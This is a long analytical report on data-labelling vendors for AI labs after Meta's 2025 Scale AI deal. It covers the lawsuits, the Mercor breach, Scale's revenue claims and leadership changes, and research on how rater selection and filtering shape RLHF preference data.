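The $2 billion a year quoted for Mercor's revenue is separate from the $2 billion valuation. It is a gross figure, which counts everything clients pay, including the money Mercor passes on to its experts. If Mercor passed on 70% (a made-up share), it would have $600 million left to pay its staff and other costs. The figure is also an annualised run rate, like several of Scale's figures, so it is not directly comparable with Surge's revenue for the whole of 2024.

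### Neutrality as a selling point

Jonathan Siddharth, Turing's chief executive, told Reuters that neutrality was "no longer optional, it's essential". This was also a sales pitch, and Scale had made much the same one when Wang called the company neutral. Scale complained to Time that smaller competitors were spreading false claims for their own benefit.

A vendor that no AI developer owns has the advantage that its owners don't profit if one lab beats another and that no rival's executive sits on its board. But it still sees the plans of several competing labs, and its staff can move to other companies. Perrigo reported that several Scale employees signed contracts with two rival vendors in the week of the deal. They presumably took knowledge of Scale's clients with them.

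Labs could avoid some of this by hiring raters themselves. Foody told Reuters that many wanted to do so to keep their data in-house. He had an interest in this, since Mercor's software could find and vet raters for the labs.

### Scale's suit against Mercor

On 3 September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, in federal court in San Francisco. Ling had joined Mercor the month before, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Scale accused him of copying more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor.

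Gizmodo reported that many of the documents concerned one large client, which the complaint calls "Customer A". Scale alleged that Ling contacted this client on Mercor's behalf while still working for Scale, and that Mercor continued to use him on the client's account. Scale called the documents "a roadmap for unfairly competing" with it in its complaint, according to Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025).

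Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha gave a different account in a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal (2025). He said Ling had told Mercor about old documents in his personal drive, but that Mercor had never opened them and had no interest in Scale's secrets. Six days before the suit, Mercor had offered to have Ling destroy the files or to find another solution, and it was still waiting for Scale's answer.

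Both sides agree that Ling had Scale's documents but disagree about whether Mercor used them. No ruling or settlement seems to have become public by October 2026. The case is also awkward for Scale because, if its account is right, one of its managers was able to copy more than 100 confidential documents to a private drive.

### The breach at Mercor

In spring 2026 Mercor had a serious security failure of its own. Attackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting programs to language models, and Mercor was among the companies affected. Mercor confirmed that the attack may have exposed sensitive data about the company and its users (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The data may also have included labs' training methods, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training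 secrets at risk* (2026). A class-action lawsuit over the breach affects more than 40,000 people.

WIRED found that Meta had paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

Mercor's independence from the labs did not protect the labs from this breach. Scale had left documents open to anyone with a link, while attackers reached Mercor through software that many other companies also used. In both cases, a supplier held confidential plans from several competing labs and could not keep them safe.

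One breach doesn't prove that independent vendors are less secure than Scale. It also reveals little about the security of Surge, Turing or Handshake, whose systems clients can't easily check. Outsiders learned about Scale's open documents because reporters searched for them.

### New leaders with the same clients

In the first weeks after the deal, clients spread their work among several vendors. Turing, Handshake and Labelbox reported new interest, and labs had good reason to avoid depending on one company again.

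By 2026, Surge and Mercor looked like the new leaders. Surge already had the highest known revenue, and Mercor's valuation had risen fivefold in little more than a year. This evidence is not conclusive, because valuations measure what investors expect. Most of the smaller vendors have also not published comparable sales, so one of them could be larger than it appears.

There were still few important buyers. Palazzolo notes in *What Meta Gains From Scale CEO Alex Wang* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had paid companies like Scale billions of dollars in recent years. The Information later reported that Mercor's growth depended on the biggest AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all customers of both Surge and Mercor. Each lab therefore had several suppliers, but a failure at one supplier could still expose several labs at once.

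## July 2025 to December 2026: what became of Scale's data business

On 16 July 2025, five weeks after the Meta deal, Scale laid off about 200 full-time employees, or 14% of its workforce, and dropped 500 contractors. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, emailed the generative AI team that day to say that some of them would be leaving and to ask them not to come to the office. Jackson reported in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (2025) that the people laid off lost their badges and computer access before 8 a.m. Scale also merged the generative AI team's 16 groups into five.

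If the 200 people laid off were 14% of the staff, Scale had about 1,430 employees, close to the roughly 1,500 that Axios had counted in June. Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees* gave a figure of 900, which would make the cut 22%, but that number came from Scale's website and was probably out of date. Droege said in September that Scale had hundreds of thousands of contributors. The 500 contractors it dropped would be at most 0.25% of them, too few to show the retreat from labelling by hand that Tom's Hardware suggested.

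Droege gave his reasons in a memo to all staff. "We ramped up our GenAI capacity too quickly over the past year," he wrote. He said this had left the company with too many layers of management and a team confused about its mission. He also mentioned "shifts in market demand", a vague phrase that could refer to both Google's departure and the labs' move from simple comparisons to expert work.

Wang had given much the same explanation for the January 2023 layoffs, saying he had hired for growth that then stopped. It is plausible this time too, because Scale had expected its sales to more than double in 2025, although they had grown only about 18% from the first half of 2024 to the second. A company that hired for that forecast would have had too many people even if every client had stayed, and losing Google made the problem worse.

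### Meta buys elsewhere and uses its own engineers

Google and OpenAI were leaving, so Scale needed Meta to be satisfied with its data. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that some Meta researchers were dissatisfied with it, though Meta disputed that the data had quality problems.

Meta kept using several suppliers. It was still a Mercor customer in spring 2026, when it paused that work because of the security breach, and lists of Scale's clients still included Meta that December.

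Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports that Meta also drafted its own engineers to label data. They were in a unit of 6,500 people, though not everyone in it may have been labelling. Staff called the unit "the gulag". In June an employee interrupted a company livestream to demand that the hosts pass on an insult to a senior executive, according to a recording heard by WIRED. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

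This is an odd thing for Meta to do. It owned 49% of one data vendor, could buy from the others, and still gave the work to some of the most expensive employees in the industry. One possible reason is that outside raters often produced work Meta couldn't use. What matters to the buyer is

cost per usable task = hourly cost × hours per task / share of tasks that pass review

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a vendor charges $100 an hour for a programmer who takes six hours to write a training task, and 40% of these tasks are good enough to use. Each usable task costs $1,500. If a Meta engineer costs $250 an hour, takes four hours per task and gets 80% of tasks accepted, each usable task costs $1,250. But if the vendor raises its pass rate to 60%, its usable tasks cost $1,000 each, which is less than the engineer's. This calculation leaves out the value of whatever the engineer would otherwise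 have built.

Meta may also have wanted to keep its training tasks secret, since no vendor sees a task that an employee writes. The breach at Mercor had recently reminded Meta of the risk of sharing tasks with vendors, though nobody seems to have reported that the breach was why Meta drafted its engineers.

Employees working as raters don't lose pay if they take too long over a task, so they have less financial reason to rush than someone on Outlier. But an engineer who resents the job may still rush.

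Meta's decision suggests that for some technical work, it valued people who knew its software and models more than a vendor's ability to find a thousand raters quickly. The decision doesn't show that outside judgment had become worthless, especially as Meta kept buying it. Having staff label data could also reduce what Meta owed Scale, if the reported minimum falls when Meta spends less on outside data.

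### Claims of a recovery

Scale's executives said throughout this period that the business was growing:

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Droege | Scale had grown every month since the deal |
| November 2025 | Dennis Cinelli, finance chief | The data business had grown every month since the deal |
| Early 2026 | Scale's review of the year | Record revenue in 2025, and a data business that was now profitable |
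| May 2026 | Scale | Revenue of just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million |

Droege made his claim in an interview at an Axios conference, recounted in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*. Almost five months after the deal, Cinelli told CNBC that people had mischaracterised it as an acqui-hire, and insisted that Scale was not "a zombie company" (*Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky*).

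Scale could truthfully report growth every month while selling less than before the deal. For example, if monthly data sales fell from $60 million to $40 million when clients left in June, and then rose by 5% a month, they would be about $54 million after six months.

In its review of the year, Scale AI (2026) claimed that data sales had grown strongly compared with 2024 and that the data business had performed best in the second half of 2025, after the deal. This would rule out the example above if "performed best" refers to sales, but it could also refer to profit, which the July cuts would have improved by themselves. If each of the 200 employees cost $250,000 a year (another made-up figure), letting them go saved Scale $50 million a year. The review did not include a figure for the data business's profit or explain how Scale had measured it.

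The total that Scale gave Forbes in May 2026, just under $1 billion, is more useful. It is at most 15% more than $870 million, and about half of the $2 billion that Scale had expected before the deal. Scale was already selling at an annual rate of about $940 million in the second half of 2024, so 2025 revenue of $990 million would be only about 5% above that rate.

Even this growth is uncertain. In August 2025 a Scale spokesperson told CNBC that the company had generated close to $1 billion in revenue in 2024, which would mean revenue hardly grew in 2025. But the spokesperson may have been rounding up generously or quoting a run rate, and Bloomberg's reporters also had the $870 million figure.

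Some accounts say revenue doubled. Komo's *AI data infrastructure*, a company profile, puts 2025 revenue at about $2 billion, "on more than $1 billion in new bookings". This seems to combine Scale's old forecast with a misreading of its annual review, which mentioned over $1 billion in new business. New business normally means signed contracts, and customers may take years to spend the money.

The $2 billion figure for 2025 revenue also conflicts with Scale's own totals. Forbes reported that Scale had brought in $2.5 billion in its entire history, but revenue of $870 million in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025 would already come to $2.87 billion.

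The $2.5 billion total also casts some doubt on older estimates. Subtracting $870 million and $990 million leaves about $640 million for all years through 2023. Sacra's estimates imply about $470 million for 2021 and 2022 together, which leaves only $170 million for 2023 and the company's first five years. So 2023 revenue was probably well below the $340 million suggested by the reported run rates, or Sacra's figures were too high.

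### How much of the money was Meta's

Scale could have grown after losing several large customers simply because Meta bought more. Sawhney and colleagues cite a Forbes estimate that Meta's yearly purchase pledge, which runs through 2030, equals nearly half of Scale's sales. This fits the reported terms, since a pledge of $450 million a year is about 45% of $990 million in sales.

That percentage compares Meta's pledged minimum with a year's sales, so it doesn't show that Meta actually supplied nearly half of Scale's revenue in 2025. Meta might have bought more than the minimum, or owed less under the clause that ties the minimum to its spending. The pledge may also not have covered all of 2025, because the deal came in June and a five-year term ending with 2030 would begin in January 2026.

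A rough calculation shows what the pledge could have been hiding. Suppose that it applied from the day of the deal and that Meta paid exactly the minimum, which comes to about $244 million for the rest of 2025. Suppose also that before June, Meta was spending at its 2024 rate, which was no more than $150 million a year. Then Meta's purchases rose by at least $160 million in 2025, but Scale's total revenue rose by only about $120 million. The change in everything else is

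change in other sales = 120 − 160 = −$40 million

Those other sales include Scale's applications business, which builds AI software for companies and governments. Scale said this business was growing quickly. If its sales rose by $100 million, other clients' spending on data must have fallen by $140 million.

The same figures make it hard for all of Scale's claims to be true at once. The company reported strong growth in data and even faster growth in applications, but the two together grew by only about $120 million. If applications accounted for $100 million of that, the data business grew by $20 million, which is not strong growth for a business that had brought in several hundred million dollars the year before.

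The picture for 2026 is similar. Forbes reported that revenue should pass $1 billion, according to Livemint. Droege said in September 2025 that applications were bringing in $200 million to $300 million, and Scale expected them to roughly double in 2026. (Axios first reported that each of Scale's businesses brought in this much, then corrected the article. Droege had called the data business "very, very large".) Taking the lower figure, applications would reach $400 million. If Meta spent its $450 million, then out of $1 billion

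data sales to everyone else = 1,000 − 400 − 450 = $150 million

Everyone else would include carmakers, robotics companies and the other AI labs. Google alone had spent that much in 2024. If applications had started from $300 million, the answer would be below zero, so at least one of these assumptions would have to be wrong. For example, revenue could be well above $1 billion, or Meta could be spending less than $450 million.

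The available figures fit a data business that relied heavily on Meta, its largest shareholder, much better than one that had won back its old customers. They don't prove that the other labs had stopped buying, and Scale could settle the question by publishing Meta's share of its sales. Cinelli told CNBC that Scale was "not captive to Meta", which may be right legally, but Scale could hardly have done without Meta's business.

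Scale at least had time to find new customers. Cinelli said the company had $1 billion on its balance sheet and didn't need to raise money soon.

### Selling AI to companies and the Pentagon

Droege responded to the loss of clients by moving investment from data labelling to applications. These are AI systems built for one customer's work, often using that customer's own documents and records. In October 2026, for example, Scale agreed to develop an assistant for Qatar University that answers students' questions about courses and deadlines and alerts advisers to students who may need help.

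Other customers included the accounting firm Ernst & Young, the oil company BP, the insurer Allianz and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. They had much less reason than the AI labs to worry about Meta's stake.

The US military was the best-known customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on one of its agreements with Scale from $100 million to $500 million. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) described the work as sifting through data and helping officials make decisions. Dan Tadross, head of Scale's public sector business, said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original contract. Gokmen (2026) reported in *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* that the agreement was with the Pentagon's AI office. Scale was also leading Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning.

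The $500 million ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, so Scale may receive less. If the Pentagon spent it all over a hypothetical five years, Scale would receive an average of $100 million a year, or about a tenth of its 2025 revenue. Scale also lost government work. Sawhney and colleagues report that in July 2026 a court upheld the award of a $708 million spy-agency contract to Enabled Intelligence, a start-up that had beaten Scale, the existing supplier.

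Scale said it had delivered more than 150,000 hours of data for robotics and similar work in 2025 and gained ten robotics customers. For language models, it planned to train systems in more realistic reinforcement-learning environments. Despite the layoffs, Scale hired more than 500 people in 2025. By October 2026 its headcount was almost the same as a year earlier, and nearly a third of its 183 open jobs were in its public sector teams.

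According to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026), applications were on track to overtake the data business within 18 months of July 2026. If so, data was still the larger business that summer, but Scale's managers did not expect this to last.

### A new chief executive and more layoffs

In May 2026 Forbes reported that Droege's title was still "interim" but that people inside Scale saw him as its long-term leader. Scale replaced him less than three months later.

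Scale AI (2026) announced on 30 July that Francis deSouza would become chief executive on 10 August, with Droege staying for some months to help. DeSouza had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, and had earlier run the genetics company Illumina. His experience was in selling technology to large organisations, which Scale now wanted to do. Dina called him a salesman rather than a scientist, which is a little dismissive, since he has two engineering degrees from MIT. DeSouza said he would focus on getting Scale's products into more businesses and governments, as well as on delivering data to AI labs.

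The announcement also named Wang as chairman of Scale's board. When he left for Meta, Scale had compared his board role to that of any outside director. A chairman usually leads board meetings and helps set their agenda, so he has more influence than an ordinary director. Wang was also Meta's chief AI officer, and the board he chaired had just chosen Scale's chief executive. Scale could still keep its promises about confidential information, but rival labs had one more reason to doubt its independence.

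On 1 December, Scale appointed Paul Vogel, a former finance chief of Spotify, to succeed Cinelli from 11 January 2027. In Scale AI's *Scale Appoints Paul Vogel as Chief Financial Officer* (2026), deSouza said the company would expand its applications business and "deepen our work with the world's leading AI labs". Vogel had helped arrange Spotify's direct listing, which put its existing shares on the stock exchange without selling new ones. Greg Martin, who deals in shares of private companies, had told CNBC a year earlier that Scale "doesn't feel like it can go public anymore". Vogel's appointment might mean that the board disagreed, but Scale has not announced plans for a listing.

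Early that month, Scale laid off dozens of people from its frontier data team, which helps AI companies improve their models. Livemint took the number from Business Insider, which got it from a person familiar with the matter. Scale confirmed the cuts without giving a number. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company was still investing in frontier data and was restructuring the team to suit "the evolving needs of our AI lab and enterprise customers".

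This was at least the second time in 17 months that Scale had cut staff who worked for AI labs and cited changing demand. The cuts could mean that labs were ordering less, or that Scale needed fewer people to manage large groups of generalists and more to build environments, in which case it might hire again. Scale also cut far fewer jobs this time, dozens compared with 200 in July 2025. Still, the layoffs make it seem less likely that Scale was rapidly deepening its work with the labs.

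### Which labs were still clients

Livemint's article on the December layoffs described Scale as producing training data for companies "such as OpenAI and Google". Both had been important customers, but there is no good evidence that either was buying training data from Scale at the end of 2026. Press summaries seem to have kept repeating an old client list.

Meta is the only major lab that clearly appears on recent lists of Scale's customers. In November 2025, CNBC found Meta among the customers on Scale's website, but not OpenAI, Google or xAI. When Vogel's appointment was announced, Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) listed Scale's clients as Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Defense Department.

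Scale claimed to have many more customers. Cinelli told CNBC that the company still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies" and was "still in business with all our customers", but he declined to discuss any of them. The second claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement that it was phasing out its work with Scale, unless a few small orders remained. By July 2026 Scale claimed only that its data supported the work of "many of the major frontier labs", which it didn't name either.

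| Lab | Latest evidence of a link with Scale | Confirmed as a current data client? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Named as a client in December 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Named on Outlier's website in 2026, after saying in June 2025 that it was leaving | No |
| Google | Its cloud division is a partner in Scale's Middle East business | No |
| Microsoft | Named on Outlier's website in 2026, and a partner on Thunderforge and in the Middle East | No |
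| xAI | Contractors said in June 2025 that its projects were on hold | No |
| Anthropic | Only earlier work | No |

Some of the labs marked "no" may well have been buying from Scale. Data contracts are usually confidential, and after June 2025 Meta's competitors had another reason not to advertise that they used Scale. Outlier's website is the best evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft might have been customers, but Outlier recruits raters and so has an interest in displaying well-known clients, and it may have been listing past ones.

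Partnerships can also make Scale's client list look longer than it is. Scale works with Google Cloud and Microsoft to supply AI systems to governments in the Middle East, but that doesn't mean either company buys human judgments for its own models. In 2025 Scale's testing laboratory published more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models, but the developers of those models aren't necessarily customers, because the laboratory can test publicly available models without their developers being clients.

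## Whose judgments trained the models

At its height, Scale was finding raters for several competing labs, so its decisions about whom to hire and remove could affect more than one company's chatbot. Those decisions could change the values in the data more when the labs' instructions left more to raters' judgment.

### Two views of the vendor's influence

The strongest argument that Scale only carried out its clients' wishes is that the labs controlled nearly everything else. They set the priorities in the guidelines, generated the answers that raters compared and could reject any batch they disliked. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also tested and taught the raters itself, which left the vendors little to do except find them. A lab with several vendors could compare their work and drop one whose raters had odd tastes. Taste also matters little on many tasks, such as checking whether a proof is correct,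 where any competent vendor should deliver the same answer.

The best argument that Scale shaped the result is that guidelines can't settle everything. A lab may ask raters to choose the more helpful answer, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. The vendor decides which of these people to recruit, who passes the test and who loses access to the work. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, for example, any taste that Scale's trusted raters shared could have influenced the gold tasks without breaking OpenAI's guidelines.

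Both views can be right, because labs want different things from raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates the roles a rater might have and works out which checks suit each one:

| What the rater is there to do | Whom to hire | Does it make sense to remove people who disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the designers' judgment to more cases | People who think like the designers | Yes |
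| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Sometimes, since experts should tend to agree |
| Give evidence about what a community thinks | A representative sample | No |
| Decide on the public's behalf | A random, representative sample | No |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT mostly fits the top row, because it chose raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. In 2022, Anthropic instead picked raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Coyne classes this as gathering evidence, though he notes that Anthropic also discussed hard cases with its raters in a chat channel, which would have passed on some of the researchers' views.

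A vendor's standard filter, which removes people who disagree with the gold answers, could therefore help one client and harm another. It brings the data closer to what a lab like OpenAI wanted in 2022, but it removes some of the opinions needed by a lab that wants to know what a varied group of people think.

Many instructions don't tell raters whose standards to apply. OpenAI's raters had to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that someone reading this can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. Different raters will probably apply different standards. The vendor's tests then favour one reading over the others, even if nobody at the vendor or the lab meant to choose one.

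### The same guidelines, three different results

Suppose the guidelines ask for the more helpful of two answers, one blunt and one gentle. Raters in group A prefer the blunt answer 80% of the time, and raters in group B prefer it 30% of the time. If a is the share of raters who belong to group A, the share of choices that go to the blunt answer is

q = a × 0.8 + (1 − a) × 0.3

The vendor might recruit mostly from group A or equally from both groups. It might also recruit equally and then use a quality filter, based on group A's taste, that removes half of group B, leaving two people from A for every one from B.

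| Pool of raters | Choices for the blunt answer | Score gap | Trained model's odds of being blunt, β = 1 | The same, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% group A | 75% | 1.10 | 3 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| Half A, half B | 55% | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Half A, half B, then half of B removed | 63% | 0.55 | 1.7 to 1 | 236 to 1 |

The last two columns use the earlier formula for a model trained to the optimum, where β is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weak penalty, the filter reduces how often the model is gentle from about one time in eight to hardly ever.

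Even a filter that the vendor would probably consider very lenient can do this. If the vendor gives each rater five gold tasks of this kind, counts the blunt answer as correct and requires only two correct answers, about 99% of group A will pass, but only 47% of group B.

The client's checks could make the filter look like an improvement. If a researcher at the lab shares group A's taste, a random rater will agree with that researcher 53% of the time in the even pool and 58% of the time after the filter.

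Whether 63% is a mistake depends on what the client wanted. If half of its users are like group B, the data now misrepresent them. If its researchers wrote the guidelines with a blunt adviser in mind, the filter has brought the data closer to what they meant. A client that knew who belonged to group B could count each of their remaining votes twice and get back to 55%, if the people who left had the same tastes as those who stayed. It can't do this with a file that lists only the winning answers.

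Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how often each person gave very different scores to similar prompts. The less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

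Filtering for self-consistency would have produced a stricter model here, even though the rule sounds neutral. The stricter verdicts may not be better, since a rater who gives nearly everything 100 will be very consistent without necessarily having thought hard about any of it. The researchers say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

### Does it matter who the raters are?

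OpenAI's InstructGPT team said the model was aligned to OpenAI's raters, its researchers, and the customers whose requests became prompts. These customers were not typical of the public, because OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waiting list that started with its own employees. The team did not claim any of these people were the right source of preferences. It warned that the average rater's choice may be the wrong guide when an answer mainly affects a minority, but it never trained a model on the choices of a group deliberately chosen to be different.

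In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys to better measure whose views a model reflects. They used it to compare models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as age, income, religion and political party. The comparison can show whose opinions a model resembles, but not whether its raters caused the resemblance.

PRISM, which Hannah Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, recorded the raters' backgrounds as well as their choices. It has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, who judged answers from 21 models. The typical participant had six conversations and made 19 comparisons. But only one person judged each prompt, so a difference between two groups' choices could come from their prompts as well as their preferences.

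Meta tried to fix some of these problems with its Community Alignment dataset. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had written or edited three of the answers to express different values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or personal freedom versus security. Choices varied a lot within every country.

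The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular reasoning and personal freedom, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to one prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards tradition.

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, which limits what any group of them can teach a model. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the data will not show what a religious rater wanted, and hiring more religious raters wouldn't help. The lab's model usually writes the candidates, so the client is more responsible for this problem than the vendor.

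Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Models trained on comparisons of these more varied answers learned to follow a chosen value. They beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time when judged on that value, compared with roughly half the time after training on ordinary answers. GPT-4o, another language model, was the judge and also made the choices used for training. The experiment shows that the candidate answers matter, but it doesn't test what happens when the raters change.

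Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested that more directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025). They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models separately on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair.

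The raters' backgrounds made a small but consistent difference. Women rated the same answers as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote text that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Changing who rated toxicity did not change the score for emotional awareness, or vice versa.

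What the researchers did with disagreement mattered more. They trained the models on the same toxicity ratings in five different ways:

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Used the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Used only one person's rating | −0.146 |
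| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Switching from the majority's rating to every rating changed the result by 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. Some of this change could come from the extra examples the model gets when every rating is kept, but averaging worked nearly as well, and it leaves one rating per answer, just as a majority vote does. The last row is less informative because people disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement probably left only about 260 of the 1,761.

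These results don't fully apply to Scale's work. The models learned from the ratings without a reward model, and all the prompts concerned gender, where people's backgrounds may matter more than on a question about spreadsheets. GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

Some evidence also suggests that background has little effect. In the same study, ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly by gender, politics or ethnicity. The only group that stood out was raters in their fifties, who found the answers less helpful. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) also reports no relevant association between people's backgrounds and how they perceive subjective texts. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in people's harm ratings.

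People with the same background also disagree with each other. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, Ali and colleagues found agreement of 0.33 to 0.44 within each group. A vendor could therefore balance its raters by gender and ethnicity and still change the data by testing them against one group's preferences. Groups A and B in the example each consist of people with similar preferences, who might be hard to identify with a demographic questionnaire.

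### Did a shared vendor make rival models alike?

Chatbots from different companies often seem alike, possibly because Scale, which has many clients, helped train them. Suppose lab X's own raters prefer the blunter of two answers 55% of the time and lab Y's prefer it 40% of the time. The labs' reward models will learn score gaps between the two answers that differ by about 0.61. If both labs then buy half their comparisons from a vendor whose raters prefer the blunter answer 75% of the time, the shares rise to 65% and 57.5% and the difference falls to 0.32, so both models become blunter and more alike.

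This can happen only if the clients share raters, rules or filters. The evidence for shared raters is indirect. Scale's contractors moved from project to project, so some of them probably judged answers for competing labs. But neither Scale nor its clients have published how many did, or how much of the data those contractors supplied.

There is less evidence that the labs used the same rules. The files that Scale left publicly accessible contained separate instructions for Google, Meta and xAI, as one would expect if each lab set its own priorities. Labs could also have copied each other's instructions without Scale's help. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, and Interconnects describes them as a popular example of such instructions.

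Of the things Scale's clients had in common, the filtering of workers is the best documented. When Remotasks left Kenya, it removed its workers there from the whole platform, so every client that used Remotasks lost them at once. Scale also used the same general methods to test and remove workers across many projects. However, it chose the gold answers separately for each project, so the same methods could have selected workers with different tastes for different clients. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this made two labs' models more similar.

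Reward models trained on the same data can still differ. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. When the prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version favored forms of "Love".

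The researchers repeated this with their own reward models, built from Llama and Gemma using the same data and training method. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, while the Gemma versions gave higher scores to words about relationships. The language models differed in the same way before any preference training.

With more training data, the reward models built on Gemma and Llama became more alike. The Gemma version learned to give higher scores to words like "choice", and the Llama version to words like "families". It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the difference substantially. A reward model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both after 100,000.

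This is evidence that sharing a vendor is not enough to make models alike. But Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, so preference data could have had a stronger effect on Llama 2 than in these experiments, which used fairly small models and one-word answers.

Some evidence suggests that different reward models best match the views of similar groups of people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models' scores on 493 OpinionQA questions with people's answers. Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model, but the order of demographic groups from best to worst matched was similar across models. The average rank correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Elle did not vary the raters, so the similarity could have come from preference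 data, the original language models or something else.

Labs also train on much of the same internet text, and some of their raters paste in answers from the same chatbots. Either could make models similar even without a shared vendor. The big labs used several vendors, so there is little reason to think Scale was the main cause, though it may have made some models slightly more alike.

### Did leaving Scale widen the pool?

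Google and OpenAI may have kept some of the same raters when they moved their orders from Scale to other vendors in 2025. Interconnects had pointed out before the Meta deal that vendors can't lock in their contractors. Someone can have accounts with Scale's Outlier, Surge's DataAnnotation and Labelbox's Alignerr, and follow the work from one to another.

In the example, a client that switches between two vendors whose pools are both 90% group A will still record 75% for the blunt answer. If it instead sends half its orders to a vendor with an even pool, the share falls to 65%. The result can also change when the people stay the same. If the members of group B who failed the first vendor's test pass the second vendor's, the share falls from 63% back to 55%.

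Press reports about the departures mostly covered contracts and revenue, so they don't show how many raters moved. Rival vendors publicized new demand but had little reason to disclose how many of their experts also worked for Scale. A lab could check for overlap between its vendors' raters without learning anyone's name. It could ask the vendors to give their raters the same few hundred comparisons and see whether the choices differed, or have an outside auditor compare encrypted lists of the people each vendor paid.

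The labs' move towards expert work has probably changed the pool of people who supply judgments more than their move away from Scale has. Labs can now buy judgments on more subjects, but the experts have more education than the public and may well have more similar views on how a chatbot should talk. Meta's decision to have its own engineers write training tasks narrows the pool further. A narrower pool matters more for deciding what counts as a considerate answer than for fixing a program, where it matters little.

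### A quick choice and a considered value

A lab might not learn what people value even from a perfectly representative pool of raters. Raters are paid to follow instructions, often with a time limit, and may never have thought about the question before.

Survey researchers had this worry long before chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many people had no settled opinion and had answered to be cooperative. Later experiments found that people often form a preference while answering, and that wording can change it. For example, they react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate.

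The researchers looked for the same problem in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In about 20% of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

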